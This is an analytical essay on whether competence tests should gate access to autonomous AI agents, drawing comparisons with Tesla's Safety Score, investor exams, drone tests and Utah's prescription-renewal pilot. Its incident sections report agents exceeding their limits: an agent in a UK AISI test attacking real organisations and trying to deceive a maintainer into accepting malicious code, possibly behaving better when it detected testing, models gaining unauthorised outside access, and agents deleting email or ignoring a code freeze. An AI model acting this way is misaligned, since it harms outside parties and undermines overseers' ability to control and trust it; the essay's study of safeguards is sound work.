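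Yue would almost certainly have passed a competence test. She first tried the agent on something unimportant, as a good course would recommend. Weeks of success then led her to trust it with her real email, which fits the complacency reading, though calling her careless would be harsh. Fortune (2026) asked what hope everyone else had if someone in her position had trouble. But if the accident had little to do with skill, ordinary users may not be much worse off than she was.

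A certificate based on an exam that covered compaction would soon be out of date, because such details change with each version of the software. It would be more reliable to have the mail program refuse any deletion until the user confirms it, because that rule doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. A stop button that worked from a phone would have reduced the damage, and so would a folder that kept deleted emails for a month. A better model might have kept the instruction when it shortened the session. In *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*, Palazzolo describes companies trying to fix the product after failures like this one.

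### Experts at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has about as much expertise in dangerous agents as anyone. In July 2026 it was comparing how seven models handled a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 19 in all. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to deceive a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

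Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

AISI would have passed a competence gate. Its expertise helped make the test dangerous, because developers trusted it to run their models with misuse filters switched off. It had also deliberately given the agents open internet access. This is a problem for the idea of reserving the least protected settings for people who prove their competence, since AISI would have chosen those settings.

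Experts also make ordinary mistakes. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task so that the agent wrongly concluded it had to exceed the intended limits to succeed. More careful checking might have prevented some of the misbehavior, and AISI has added checks. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Tighter network limits would probably have prevented most of the unsanctioned actions. Willison wrote that the lack of any such limits surprised him most. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, but AISI's security team didn't notice until July 28, when its general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The team then stopped the runs within about an hour. Backups would have helped little,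 because restoring AISI's own files can't withdraw a message that a stranger has already read.

It is less clear whether a better model would have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or the models realising that someone was testing them. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

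A skilled maintainer who wasn't using the agent stopped the malicious code. Limiting access to competent users can't make the people an attack targets better at spotting it.

### What incident reports leave out

These cases don't show how often agents go wrong, because nobody knows how many people gave OpenClaw their inbox or Replit's agent a live database without trouble. Even when a company publishes a total, the rate depends on what the company counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had wrongly been told they had no internet access.

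Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000. It later scanned about 481 million and found all four but no others as serious, or one in 120 million. The larger set included many transcripts from training and from tests unrelated to security, where such an incident was much less likely. Neither rate is much of a guide to customers' use, because their versions of Claude have safeguards that these tests switched off.

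Some victims also get more news coverage than others. Lemkin and Yue both described their accidents on X, and their jobs made the stories more interesting. A retired teacher whose agent deleted her holiday photos would probably get less attention, and she might not realise that the agent had done it. Published incidents may therefore overstate how often experts have accidents compared with novices, which would make a competence gate look less useful than it is.

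Reports sometimes disagree about what happened. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says her agent reportedly tried to delete emails. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds. According to Fortune, the researcher Kate Crawford said at a technology conference in March that it had deleted the entire inbox. An estimate of the harm would depend heavily on which account was used.

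Usage records avoid some of these problems, but the companies that hold them also sell the agents. Anthropic benefits if customers approve fewer actions by hand. It reports that teams and businesses using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and it advises governments not to require approval of every action. It may be right, and it published several alternative explanations for its own results. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm Anthropic commissioned, also found that none of the firm's prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But that test did not measure how well experienced users supervise the software.

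Outside scrutiny can turn up incidents that a company missed. Anthropic missed the fourth security incident, from January 2026, in its first search. It found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with the evaluation group METR. Unlike drug makers under the FDA's new rule, these AI companies mostly chose for themselves what to look for and what to publish.

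## Competence tests already used for cars, investments and drones

Hardly any AI agent has had a competence gate, so the companies' records can't show what one would achieve. Some other products have had similar gates. Tesla made customers drive well for a week before they could try a new driver-assistance system. Americans have to take a test before they fly a drone and may soon be able to enter a risky part of the investment market by passing an exam.

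### A week of careful driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. This is a lot like supervising an agent, except that the driver may have only a second to react. Until September 2021, only about 2,000 drivers had the beta version, according to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*. Tesla then let other customers request it with a button on the car's screen. The car recorded how they drove and gave them a Safety Score out of 100. Tesla North's *How Tesla’s Safety Score (Beta) is Calculated* (2021) reported that Tesla used a seven-day score to decide who was eligible.

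Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* gives a formula with the same five factors, based on 6 billion miles of driving. It first predicts P, the number of collisions per million miles:

P = 0.682854 × 1.014495^W × 1.127294^B × 1.019630^T × 1.001444^F × 1.317958^D

- W is the number of collision warnings per 1,000 miles.
- B is the percentage of braking time that the driver spends braking hard.
- T is the same percentage for sharp turns.
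- F is the percentage of time spent less than one second behind the car in front, out of all the time spent within three seconds of it at 50 mph or more.
- D is 1 if the car has switched off Autosteer, an older steering feature, because the driver ignored three warnings to pay attention. Otherwise it is 0.

The score is then 115.38 − 22.53P. A driver with no recorded faults has a P of 0.68 and scores 100.

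Only D, the penalty for ignoring three warnings, has anything to do with supervision. Tesla didn't count collision warnings, hard braking or the other factors while Autosteer was on. Ignoring three warnings lowered a perfect daily score to about 95, as did a single collision warning in 50 miles or braking hard for 2.3% of braking time. Someone who kept a hand on the wheel and daydreamed might have lost no points. Tesla was mostly testing how well people drove by themselves. People who drive well may also supervise well, but the formula isn't evidence of that.

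The formula also rewarded some odd behaviour. Drivers lost points for braking hard at a yellow light but not for speeding through it. Tesla later exempted braking for yellow lights that the car detects, but only on cars with newer computers. Miles on Autosteer counted toward the total used for the warning rate, so a driver with one warning in 50 miles could raise the score from 95 to 98 by driving another 50 on Autosteer. Tesla later changed this too.

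The score also belonged to the car and not to the driver. A careful woman could have earned access for her reckless husband.

In November 2022 Tesla opened the beta to everyone in North America who had bought it, whatever their score. The following February it recalled the software under pressure from the US road safety regulator, which had found that the car could, for example, drive straight on from a turn-only lane. Drivers were supposed to catch such mistakes, but Tesla responded by updating the software rather than bringing back the score.

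It isn't clear whether the gate prevented any crashes. When Tesla dropped it, drivers with low scores got the same software as drivers with high ones, so Tesla could have compared their crash rates to learn whether the score predicted how well they supervised the software. It does not appear to have published such a comparison. Crash rates from the gated period alone would be weak evidence of the gate's effect, because the beta's first users had volunteered and knew that it was experimental.

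In 2021, Tesla customers needed a good Safety Score to get the FSD software. Tesla still calculates the score, now mainly to give drivers feedback and set insurance prices. Tesla's *Safety Score* describes a version in which every mile driven with FSD counts as a perfect 100, so someone who scores 70 when driving by hand and uses FSD for 80% of their miles gets a combined score of 94. This may be fair if FSD really is the safer driver, but it gives the same credit to attentive and bored supervisors.

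### Wealth, questionnaires and an exam for investors

In the European Union and Britain, firms that sell complex investment products without giving advice must ask whether the customer has enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks. These products include contracts for difference, which are bets on a price that people usually make with borrowed money. If the answers suggest that the product is inappropriate, the firm must warn the customer but can still accept the order, so the appropriateness test is closer to a warning label than to a gate. The firm asking the questions also earns money when the customer trades.

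When the EU's markets regulator restricted contracts for difference in 2018, it reported that most retail accounts lost money on them. These losses don't prove that the competence questionnaires failed, since people can understand a bad bet and still make it. The regulator limited how much customers could borrow and made firms ensure that nobody could lose more than the money in their account, rather than relying on a harder questionnaire. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a cap on payments, which protects people whether or not they understood the warning.

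The United States has mostly used wealth to restrict access to private investments. Private companies can sell shares with fewer disclosures if they sell mainly to "accredited investors". People generally qualify with a net worth above $1 million or an income above $200,000, or $300,000 for a couple. The reasoning, according to ACC Docket's *Redefining the Accredited Investor*, is that such people are sophisticated enough to understand the risks and can afford to lose the money.

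Wealth is a poor measure of sophistication because it qualifies a lottery winner to invest in private assets but not an accounting teacher on an ordinary salary. On September 30, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission asked for comments on letting people qualify by passing an exam. SEC (2026) also lists professional credentials that might count, such as a public accountant's licence. FINRA, the industry body that examines stockbrokers, would write the exam. It would have about 75 questions, take two hours and cost about $100, according to Hunter (2026), in *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*. Anyone aged 18 or over could sit it, and a pass would be valid for ten years.

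The House of Representatives passed bills in 2023 and July 2025 that would require the SEC to set up a similar exam. *Can You Make the Grade?* (2025) lists the topics as financial statements, types of securities and the risks of investing in private companies. According to ACC Docket, the exam would be free and hard enough that only financially sophisticated people would be likely to pass. The 2025 bill was still with a Senate committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3339 (119th) Bill Overview*.

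Both plans would add the exam as an alternative to wealth, so nobody who now qualifies would have to take it. The lottery winner would still qualify without knowing what a balance sheet is. The exam would admit more suitable people but wouldn't exclude any unsuitable person who qualifies under the present rule. State securities regulators objected to an earlier proposal on similar grounds. NASAA's *Accredited Investor Comment Letter* (2020) called the idea of accrediting people through tests "deeply flawed" and complained that the SEC was widening the market without adding any protection for investors.

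The wealth test also roughly measures whether someone can survive a loss, which the exam would not. The accounting teacher might understand a start-up's finances better than most millionaires and still lose her retirement savings when it fails. Limiting the share of their savings that people who qualify by exam could invest would help. Users of AI agents also differ in both their understanding of the risks and their ability to recover. Someone who has no idea how an agent could wreck their files but could restore everything in ten minutes probably needs a gate less than someone who knows exactly how it could happen but has no backup.

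Even well-informed customers can't see some risks. Hunter describes a warning from SEC staff about how funds value private loans, which rarely trade and so have no market price. An exam could teach people that these valuations involve a lot of judgement, but it wouldn't let them check whether a particular fund had valued its loans correctly. Users of coding agents have the same difficulty when a permission prompt doesn't show what a command will do.

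### Two tests for drone pilots

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has one test for people who fly drones for fun and a harder one for people who fly them for work. Congress requires hobbyists to pass a safety test, but they can correct every wrong answer until they reach 100%, according to the FAA's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)*. The training takes about half an hour, according to *Take The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)* by UAV Coach, one of the organisations that run the test. RotatePilot's *FAA Knowledge Test Pass Rates 2025, by Exam* describes the format of the commercial exam, and the FAA's *2025 Airman Knowledge Tests* gives its results.

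| | Recreational test (TRUST) | Commercial exam |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | $175 |
| Time | About 30 minutes, no limit | Two hours at most |
| Standard | All answers right, after corrections | 70% of 60 questions |
| Result | Everyone who finishes passes | 83% of 73,914 attempts passed in 2025 |

TRUST is in effect a short course with a certificate at the end. It keeps out only people who haven't heard of it or don't bother to take it, and any beginner who makes an honest attempt gets to fly. That suits a rule meant to tell people things they didn't know, such as where drones aren't allowed. It would not identify people who can't learn those things or who will ignore them.

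Drone pilots must show their TRUST certificate if the police or the FAA ask, but the organisations that run the test keep no record of the certificates, so pilots who lose theirs have to retake it. This protects privacy but makes the test hard to evaluate, because nobody can look up whether the pilot in an accident had taken it. An AI company that let people unlock a feature anonymously would face the same trade-off, but could mostly avoid it by storing the test result with the account's error logs, without the user's name.

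Candidates failed the commercial exam about 12,600 times in 2025. The pass rate had been 87% in 2023, according to the FAA, so either the exam has become harder or candidates have become less prepared. These figures count attempts, not people, and candidates can retake the exam. If someone has a 30% chance of passing each time and doesn't improve, they have a 76% chance of passing within four attempts. Many people do learn between attempts, but when retakes are unlimited, passing depends partly on willingness to keep trying.

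Candidates also don't have to fly a drone. Autonomy Global's *Certified Isn't the Same as Competent*, an article in the drone trade press, argues that a multiple-choice exam can't show whether someone will fly safely in busy airspace. It reports 1,860 drone sightings in a year and a series of FAA fines, including one of $36,770 for flying near emergency aircraft during a wildfire. The argument is plausible, but the article doesn't report how many offenders held a certificate. If most of them had never taken either test, the problem would be evasion, which a harder exam wouldn't fix.

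We also can't tell from the sightings whether the tests reduced harm. GAO, the congressional watchdog, quotes FAA forecasts that imply nearly 3 million drones in the US, or about 1,500 for each sighting. A sighting usually doesn't show who was flying. Many dangerous flights presumably go unseen, and some sightings may not involve a drone. In April 2026, the crew of an airliner approaching San Diego reported hitting a drone, but neither the airline nor the FAA found physical evidence of a collision.

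Which of the two tests a pilot needs also depends on the purpose of the flight, which is strange because the purpose doesn't change the danger to people below. Someone who films a beach for fun needs only TRUST, but if she flies the same drone over the same beach to sell the footage, she needs the commercial certificate. A gate for AI agents that covered business accounts but not personal ones would have the same flaw.

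The FAA has lately relied more on punishment. According to Autonomy Global, it made legal action mandatory for drone violations in January 2026, with penalties of up to $75,000. The FAA also lets pilots use an app to get permission to fly near airports almost immediately. The app applies airspace rules that pilots would otherwise have to work out themselves, much as the statin software applied medical criteria for its users, but it helps only pilots who know they should use it.

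### Countries with and without enforced prescriptions

Test results can't show how people's habits change when they know an expert will check their decisions. Peltzman (1987), in *The Health Effects of Mandatory Prescriptions*, looked for such changes across whole populations. He found that countries with enforced prescription laws had more fatal poisonings, and Flanigan cites this as one of her arguments against those laws. He also compared accidental poisonings in the US before and after a 1938 law, according to *Prescription-Only Requirements*, a page on a website critical of prescription laws.

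Removing the doctor might do less harm than it seems, according to the same page, because people who can buy a drug freely have to decide whether they need advice, and so have a motive to learn when they do. They would then mostly buy drugs for which a doctor adds little. A short trial would miss this, because it can take years to learn which problems are safe to handle alone. By the same reasoning, people who use agents without a gate may gradually learn which jobs not to give them, though some will lose files before they do.

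The comparison between countries has serious weaknesses. A government that can enforce prescription rules can probably record causes of death more accurately, so more of its poisonings would show up in the statistics. It may have brought in the rules because poisonings were common. People in countries with strict rules may have more strong medicines at home. Any of these could produce Peltzman's result even if the rules saved lives.

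The American comparison avoids the differences between countries, but other things changed at the same time. The 1938 law also made companies show that new drugs were safe before selling them, which should have reduced poisonings, while powerful new drugs were arriving that should have increased them. Poisonings are also a narrow measure of health. They leave out people who treat themselves with the wrong drug while their real illness gets worse, and people who go without a useful drug because they can't afford to see a doctor.

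The American case is still the closer match for AI agents, because the 1938 law and the rules that followed it required a doctor's prescription for drugs that many people had been buying freely. A competence gate would similarly restrict customers who already have agents. Peltzman's work is too weak to predict how those customers would respond, but it is a reason to measure what they do, including whether they become less careful.

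### Coaching, pressure and people wrongly kept out

Of these gates, only Tesla's was based on what people did. In principle that is better than asking what they know, because plenty of people know they shouldn't tailgate and do it anyway. But a company can't watch people supervise a system they don't have yet, so Tesla watched them do something else. Watching them supervise Autosteer, which many of its customers were already doing, would have been a better test. An AI company could look at how people handle a less autonomous version of its agent before offering them a more autonomous one.

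People also behave differently when they know what a test rewards. Tesla told drivers how to raise their scores, for instance by leaving more room and braking earlier. Drivers who keep following this advice become safer, but a driver who follows it for seven days and then goes back to tailgating has gained access without becoming any safer. Prep courses for the commercial drone exam usually cost less than $500 and raise the same doubt. Coaching does no harm to a test like TRUST, whose purpose is to teach, but it makes a test that predicts behaviour from a short sample much less reliable. Retesting people later without warning would show how much of the improvement had lasted.

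Sellers have a reason to want an easier gate. Many of the drivers waiting for Tesla's beta had already paid for it and could complain about the delay. *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam* (Alois, 2026) reports that the head of the trading app Robinhood argued for the wider investor rules in the Wall Street Journal on November 30. He may be right that the present rule is unfair, but his company would also gain customers for private investments. *FINRA cuts exam retake waiting periods for aspiring brokers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA, which would write the investor exam, will shorten the waits for retaking its existing broker exams from January 19. That change may be harmless, since waiting longer doesn't teach candidates finance.

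Some gates have become looser, but the FAA made its penalties tougher, and European regulators restricted contracts for difference over the industry's objections. Three or four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an AI company shouldn't alone decide how hard its own test is. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been moving toward fewer checks on their agents, and a test that turned away paying customers would face immediate pressure to be made easier.

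People whom a gate wrongly excludes are easy to overlook because they don't appear in accident statistics. Teslarati reported that the Safety Score marked down some driving that most people would consider cautious, which kept several drivers out of the beta. The accounting teacher has been shut out of private investments for her whole career, and no regulator counts the gains she missed. The FDA knew from the Opill study that 197 suitable people hadn't chosen the pill, but Tesla, the SEC and the FAA have published no such figure for their gates.

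A company could estimate how well a competence test predicts accidents by letting in a random sample of the people who fail and comparing their accidents with those of people who pass. If the two groups did equally well, the test would be excluding people without making anyone safer. Such an experiment would be irresponsible with a car that might hit a pedestrian, but much easier to justify with an AI agent that works on backed-up files and has no access to email or money.

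## What a trial of unsupervised AI agent use would measure

Letting some people who fail a competence test use the agent would show whether the test predicts accidents, but not whether the company could prevent more accidents by making the agent safer. A trial modelled on the studies used to decide whether a prescription drug can be sold without a prescription could address both questions. The design below is hypothetical and is not taken from a published protocol. It concerns a single agent with access to a household's email, files and payments.

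### Understanding the set-up screens

The company would first test whether people understand the screens they see when they set up the agent. As with a drug label, they could look back at the screens while answering. The most important messages would cover what the agent can do without asking and what nobody can undo:

- The agent can send email in your name without asking first.
- Nobody can recall a sent email or a transfer to a new payee.
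- You can restore a deleted file for 30 days.
- Telling the agent to leave a folder alone doesn't remove its access to that folder.
- An email from a stranger may contain instructions that the agent follows.
- The stop button prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones.

An interviewer would then ask about invented households. Suppose Maria tells the agent to leave her tax folder alone but doesn't switch off its access. Could the agent still delete her tax return? The right answer is yes, because her instruction doesn't remove the agent's access. Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit failed for the same reason.

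The list should be short. Opill's label had to meet its target on all 14 of its most important messages. If each message had an independent 90% chance of meeting its target, the label would have only a 23% chance of meeting all 14.

The expected score also affects how many people the study needs. According to the FDA, Opill's maker planned for 475 participants because, if 92.5% of them answered correctly, the confidence interval would extend about 2.5 percentage points either way, so its lower end would just reach the 90% target. A company that expected 91% would need more than 3,000 people, so rewriting the screen would probably be better.

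### Deciding who should decline

Participants would next say what they would let the agent do in their own home. They would answer separately for email, files and payments, because a household may be suitable for agent use in one of these areas but not another. Researchers would look at participants' accounts and backups only after hearing these answers.

A therapist whose inbox contains messages from patients should not let the agent read it. A man who pays his mother's bills from her account should not give the agent payment access unless she has agreed. A student with only one copy of her thesis should back it up before allowing unsupervised file changes.

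An independent panel would decide who is unsuitable, since the company has a reason to be lenient. It might include a security engineer, a fraud specialist and a privacy adviser. They would set the rules in advance and classify each household separately, without knowing what the participant had decided.

The study would need to check how often panel members agree with each other. If two members each rejected a random fifth of households, they would agree on 68% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. With 91% raw agreement, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.72 out of a maximum of 1. If the members couldn't agree about payments, for example, the study couldn't determine whether participants had judged payments correctly.

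The company would also have to recruit unsuitable people deliberately, without telling them why they were chosen. Otherwise, if one household in ten were unsuitable, it would need to recruit about 2,000 participants to find 200 unsuitable ones.

### Eight weeks at home

Participants would then use the agent for eight weeks on their own tasks, without help from the researchers. The agent would pay from a separate account holding $200. The researchers would copy the files every hour to a place the agent couldn't reach, and they would reimburse losses.

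These precautions would apply to everyone, so comparisons between groups would still be fair. But people may be more careless with a trial's $200 than with their savings, which makes the overall accident rate a poor guide to ordinary use.

If the agent tried to pay someone $900, the spending limit would block the payment and the log would still record the attempt. Drug trials have no equivalent safeguard, so researchers can only turn away people whom the drug might harm, as they did in the Opill trial.

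Logs would also replace the diaries that proved unreliable in the Opill trial. They would record each action, each permission prompt, how long the prompt stayed on the screen and how the user answered. A household's inbox contains messages from people who never agreed to join a study, so the full log should stay on the participant's computer. The researchers would receive only each action's type, time and result.

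| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Suitable settings | Share of households whose permissions the panel approves in week eight |
| Noticing errors | Share of planted errors that someone or something catches before they take effect |
| Stopping the agent | Number of further actions the agent takes after it starts going wrong |
| Recovery | Share of participants who restore a deleted decoy folder within a day |
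| Harm to others | Misdirected messages, leaked information and wrong payments that affect non-users |
| Benefit | Tasks the agent finishes and the user accepts |

The planted errors would be harmless. The agent might propose paying a $12 bill twice, with the second payment going to the researchers, or address a reply to the wrong Anna at an email address that belongs to the study. The consent form would mention these tests but not when they would happen. Six errors in eight weeks might be enough, and planting them more often would put people on their guard. Researchers would also count how often people reject correct actions, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

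An automatically blocked problem should count as caught, even if the user never saw it. Otherwise a safer agent would score badly because it left its user no problems to notice.

Harm to people other than the user is the hardest outcome to record. Each email from the agent could include a link for reporting problems, but the link would reveal that an agent was involved, which might change how recipients reply. People who don't know their information was leaked also wouldn't report it.

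### Open access, a gate or safer defaults

Researchers would randomly assign each household to one of three groups:

- In the open-access group, everyone could use the agent at its most autonomous setting.
- In the gate group, people who passed a competence test would get that setting too. Those who failed would get a version that asks before every action.
- In the safer-defaults group, everyone would get automatic backups, a ten-minute delay on outgoing email and a block on payments to new payees until the user confirmed them.

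Everyone would take the competence test before being assigned to a group, but the result would affect only people in the gate group. The open-access group would show whether people who failed the test had more accidents than people who passed. Taking the test might itself make people more careful, so a random quarter of the open-access group could skip it to let researchers measure this effect.

The results for the gated group must include the people who failed the test. Comparing only those who passed with everyone under open access would make almost any selective test look good, because only the first group would have been selected. Including the people who failed would also show how much benefit the gate denied to those among them who would have managed well.

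Task knowledge, AI knowledge and supervision practice may each affect the outcome, so researchers would measure all three with short exercises instead of asking people to rate themselves. Classing each person as high or low on each skill gives eight types of participant. Researchers would randomise within each type so that the three trial groups have a similar mix. They could then see, for example, whether the gate mainly helps people who know their finances well but have never supervised an agent.

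### How many people the trial needs

In a deselection study the size of Opill's breast cancer study, very few people could decide the result. In Opill's study, 195 of the 206 women correctly refused, which met the 90% target. The study would still have passed with 194 correct refusals but failed with 193. Even if 95% of all such people would refuse correctly, a study of this size would miss the target about 23% of the time.

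Suppose that households under open access catch 50% of planted errors and the company hopes a gate will raise this to 60%. Researchers would need about 513 independent errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, allowing for three comparisons between groups. The six errors in each household aren't independent, because a careless person may miss them all. If the correlation between errors in the same household is 0.3, six errors provide about as much information as 2.4 independent ones, so each group would need about 214 households.

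If people dropped out at the same rate as in the Opill trial, the company would have to enroll about 400 households per group. It would need four times as many to detect a difference of ten percentage points in the gate's effect between skilled and unskilled users, assuming equal numbers of each.

Measuring the gate's effect on real accidents would require a much larger trial. Suppose one open-access household in 1,000 suffered a serious loss and the gate halved that rate. Detecting the difference would take about 47,000 households in each group, and more if the trial made several comparisons. The planted errors make a smaller trial possible, but someone who catches a duplicate $12 bill may still miss a fraudulent invoice.

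Serious accidents may still be possible even if none occur in a trial. If each user independently has a probability p of a serious accident, the chance that none of n users has one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a highest plausible rate of about 3/n.

| Users without serious harm | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 883 | 1 in 294 |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 |
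| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

An agent trial the size of Opill's, with 883 users and no serious harm, could not rule out a serious-harm rate of about 3,400 per million users. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 users with no serious harm, or about 47,400 if one of them were harmed. Few companies would run a trial that large. They could instead reach that many users by releasing the agent gradually and monitoring it. They would have to report accidents, much as the FDA requires companies to report failures of an extra condition of sale.

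### The FDA's hypothetical therapist

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked outside advisers what evidence it should want before software replaces a professional. Its example, described in the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), was a hypothetical chatbot that provides therapy at home to adults with major depression. A doctor has diagnosed a patient who refuses ordinary therapy but is willing to try the software, and the doctor prescribes it.

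The FDA then asked about three nonprescription versions. The first would treat people who already had a diagnosis. The second would itself diagnose and treat depression. The third would do the same for several conditions related to sadness, so the user might never have seen a professional about any of them.

According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the advisers thought all three were significantly riskier than the prescription version, and that the one for several conditions was the riskiest. They would consider over-the-counter treatment only for people with mild depression and an existing diagnosis, and they wanted evidence as strong as for supervised use. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that the advisers seemed shocked by the questions and sometimes lost for words.

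They were partly concerned that a chatbot might miss a sign that someone was suicidal. They wanted trials to count such misses and didn't think comparing users with people on a waiting list would be enough. They also suggested that an autonomous device might have to perform as well as one with human involvement, a comparison the Opill trial didn't make.

The household trial could add a fourth group in which a trained assistant approves the agent's actions. If both assisted and unassisted households avoided serious errors 90% of the time, the trial would need about 565 households in each of these two groups to show that unassisted households did no more than five percentage points worse. However, the assistant would see the family's email, which might discourage more careful families from taking part.

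Speakers at the meeting also doubted that warnings would work. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research group NCHR, argued that patients who avoid therapy were unlikely to heed them. Tom Maddox, an adviser, said that reminders alone couldn't overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators might have to limit what the systems may do. Maddox's point is a reason to test safer defaults as well as a gate.

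The advisers discussed an imaginary product and had no trial results to assess. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The advisers' answers show what these experts would ask for, but they might ask for something else if they reviewed a real application.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah plans to withdraw the professional in stages. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). They include lovastatin and rosuvastatin, the statins tested for nonprescription use in CUSTOM and TACTiC.

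The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how software renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a prescription database for a newer dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. It either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a doctor.

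The doctors' role would shrink in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Utah limits what the software may do on its own according to how many cases it has handled, and doesn't require patients to pass a test of medical knowledge. The proposal in the agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

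Results from the first five months appeared in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were too cautious. Out of every 100 requests, the software acting alone would have approved about six or seven that a doctor questioned and referred about nine that doctors thought it could have approved.

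Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports a higher figure. When a doctor questioned a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. But renewals that the first doctor accepted apparently didn't get a second review, so the procedure could raise the approval rate but not lower it. Opill's deselection rate rose in a similar way when the company counted people who hadn't bought the pill. Having two doctors review a random sample of all the cases would produce fairer figures. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

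The pilot's size limits what it can show about rare mistakes. If nobody came to serious harm in the first two phases, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 417. Suppose that in the third phase the software handled 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was dangerous. Doctors who reviewed a random 10% would need about 15 months for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous renewal, though pharmacists or patients might notice one sooner.

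The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board asked the state to suspend the pilot, which it had learned about only after its launch. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test and that a doctor was still reviewing every refill.

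The dispute is partly about what to compare the software with. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical contact with the patient. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed whether to require access to patients' health records, and it considered how much information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew. If clinicians ordinarily review renewals only briefly, imperfect software might still be an improvement. To find out, doctors could review renewals by clinicians and by the software without knowing which were which.

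About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had postponed most of those measurements to later phases. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in its first phase. The results so far therefore come from a
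period when a doctor checked every renewal, and they can't show what happens once doctors stop doing so.

### Agents that earn autonomy

Utah's phases apply to one job and pool the results from all patients. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill and each organisation. The agent at first only observes. It then writes drafts, all of which a person reviews, and later prepares actions that a person must approve. At the top tier it acts alone under monitoring. An agent might reach that tier for filing receipts while still needing approval for every payment.

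An agent's promotion to the upper tiers depends mainly on its correction rate, the share of recent outputs that a person had to correct. The rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. If the system has a reliable quality score, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic if the correction rate gets too high or the agent encounters work too different from what it has seen before.

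Read literally, the rule has a flaw that would be easy to fix. An agent that never needed correction could never earn a promotion, because its correction rate would already be zero and couldn't fall.

A low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention, a problem Weber and Taneja acknowledge. In Anthropic's test, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, an agent that was wrong 20% of the time would have a correction rate of 2.7%. Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional errors to check the reviewer. Dividing the correction rate by the share of planted errors caught would give a rough estimate of the true error rate.

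Earned autonomy still depends on the user's competence. Weber and Taneja assume that a professional directs the agent and knows what good work looks like. Someone who can't tell a good tax return from a bad one would give the agent more autonomy for the wrong reasons.

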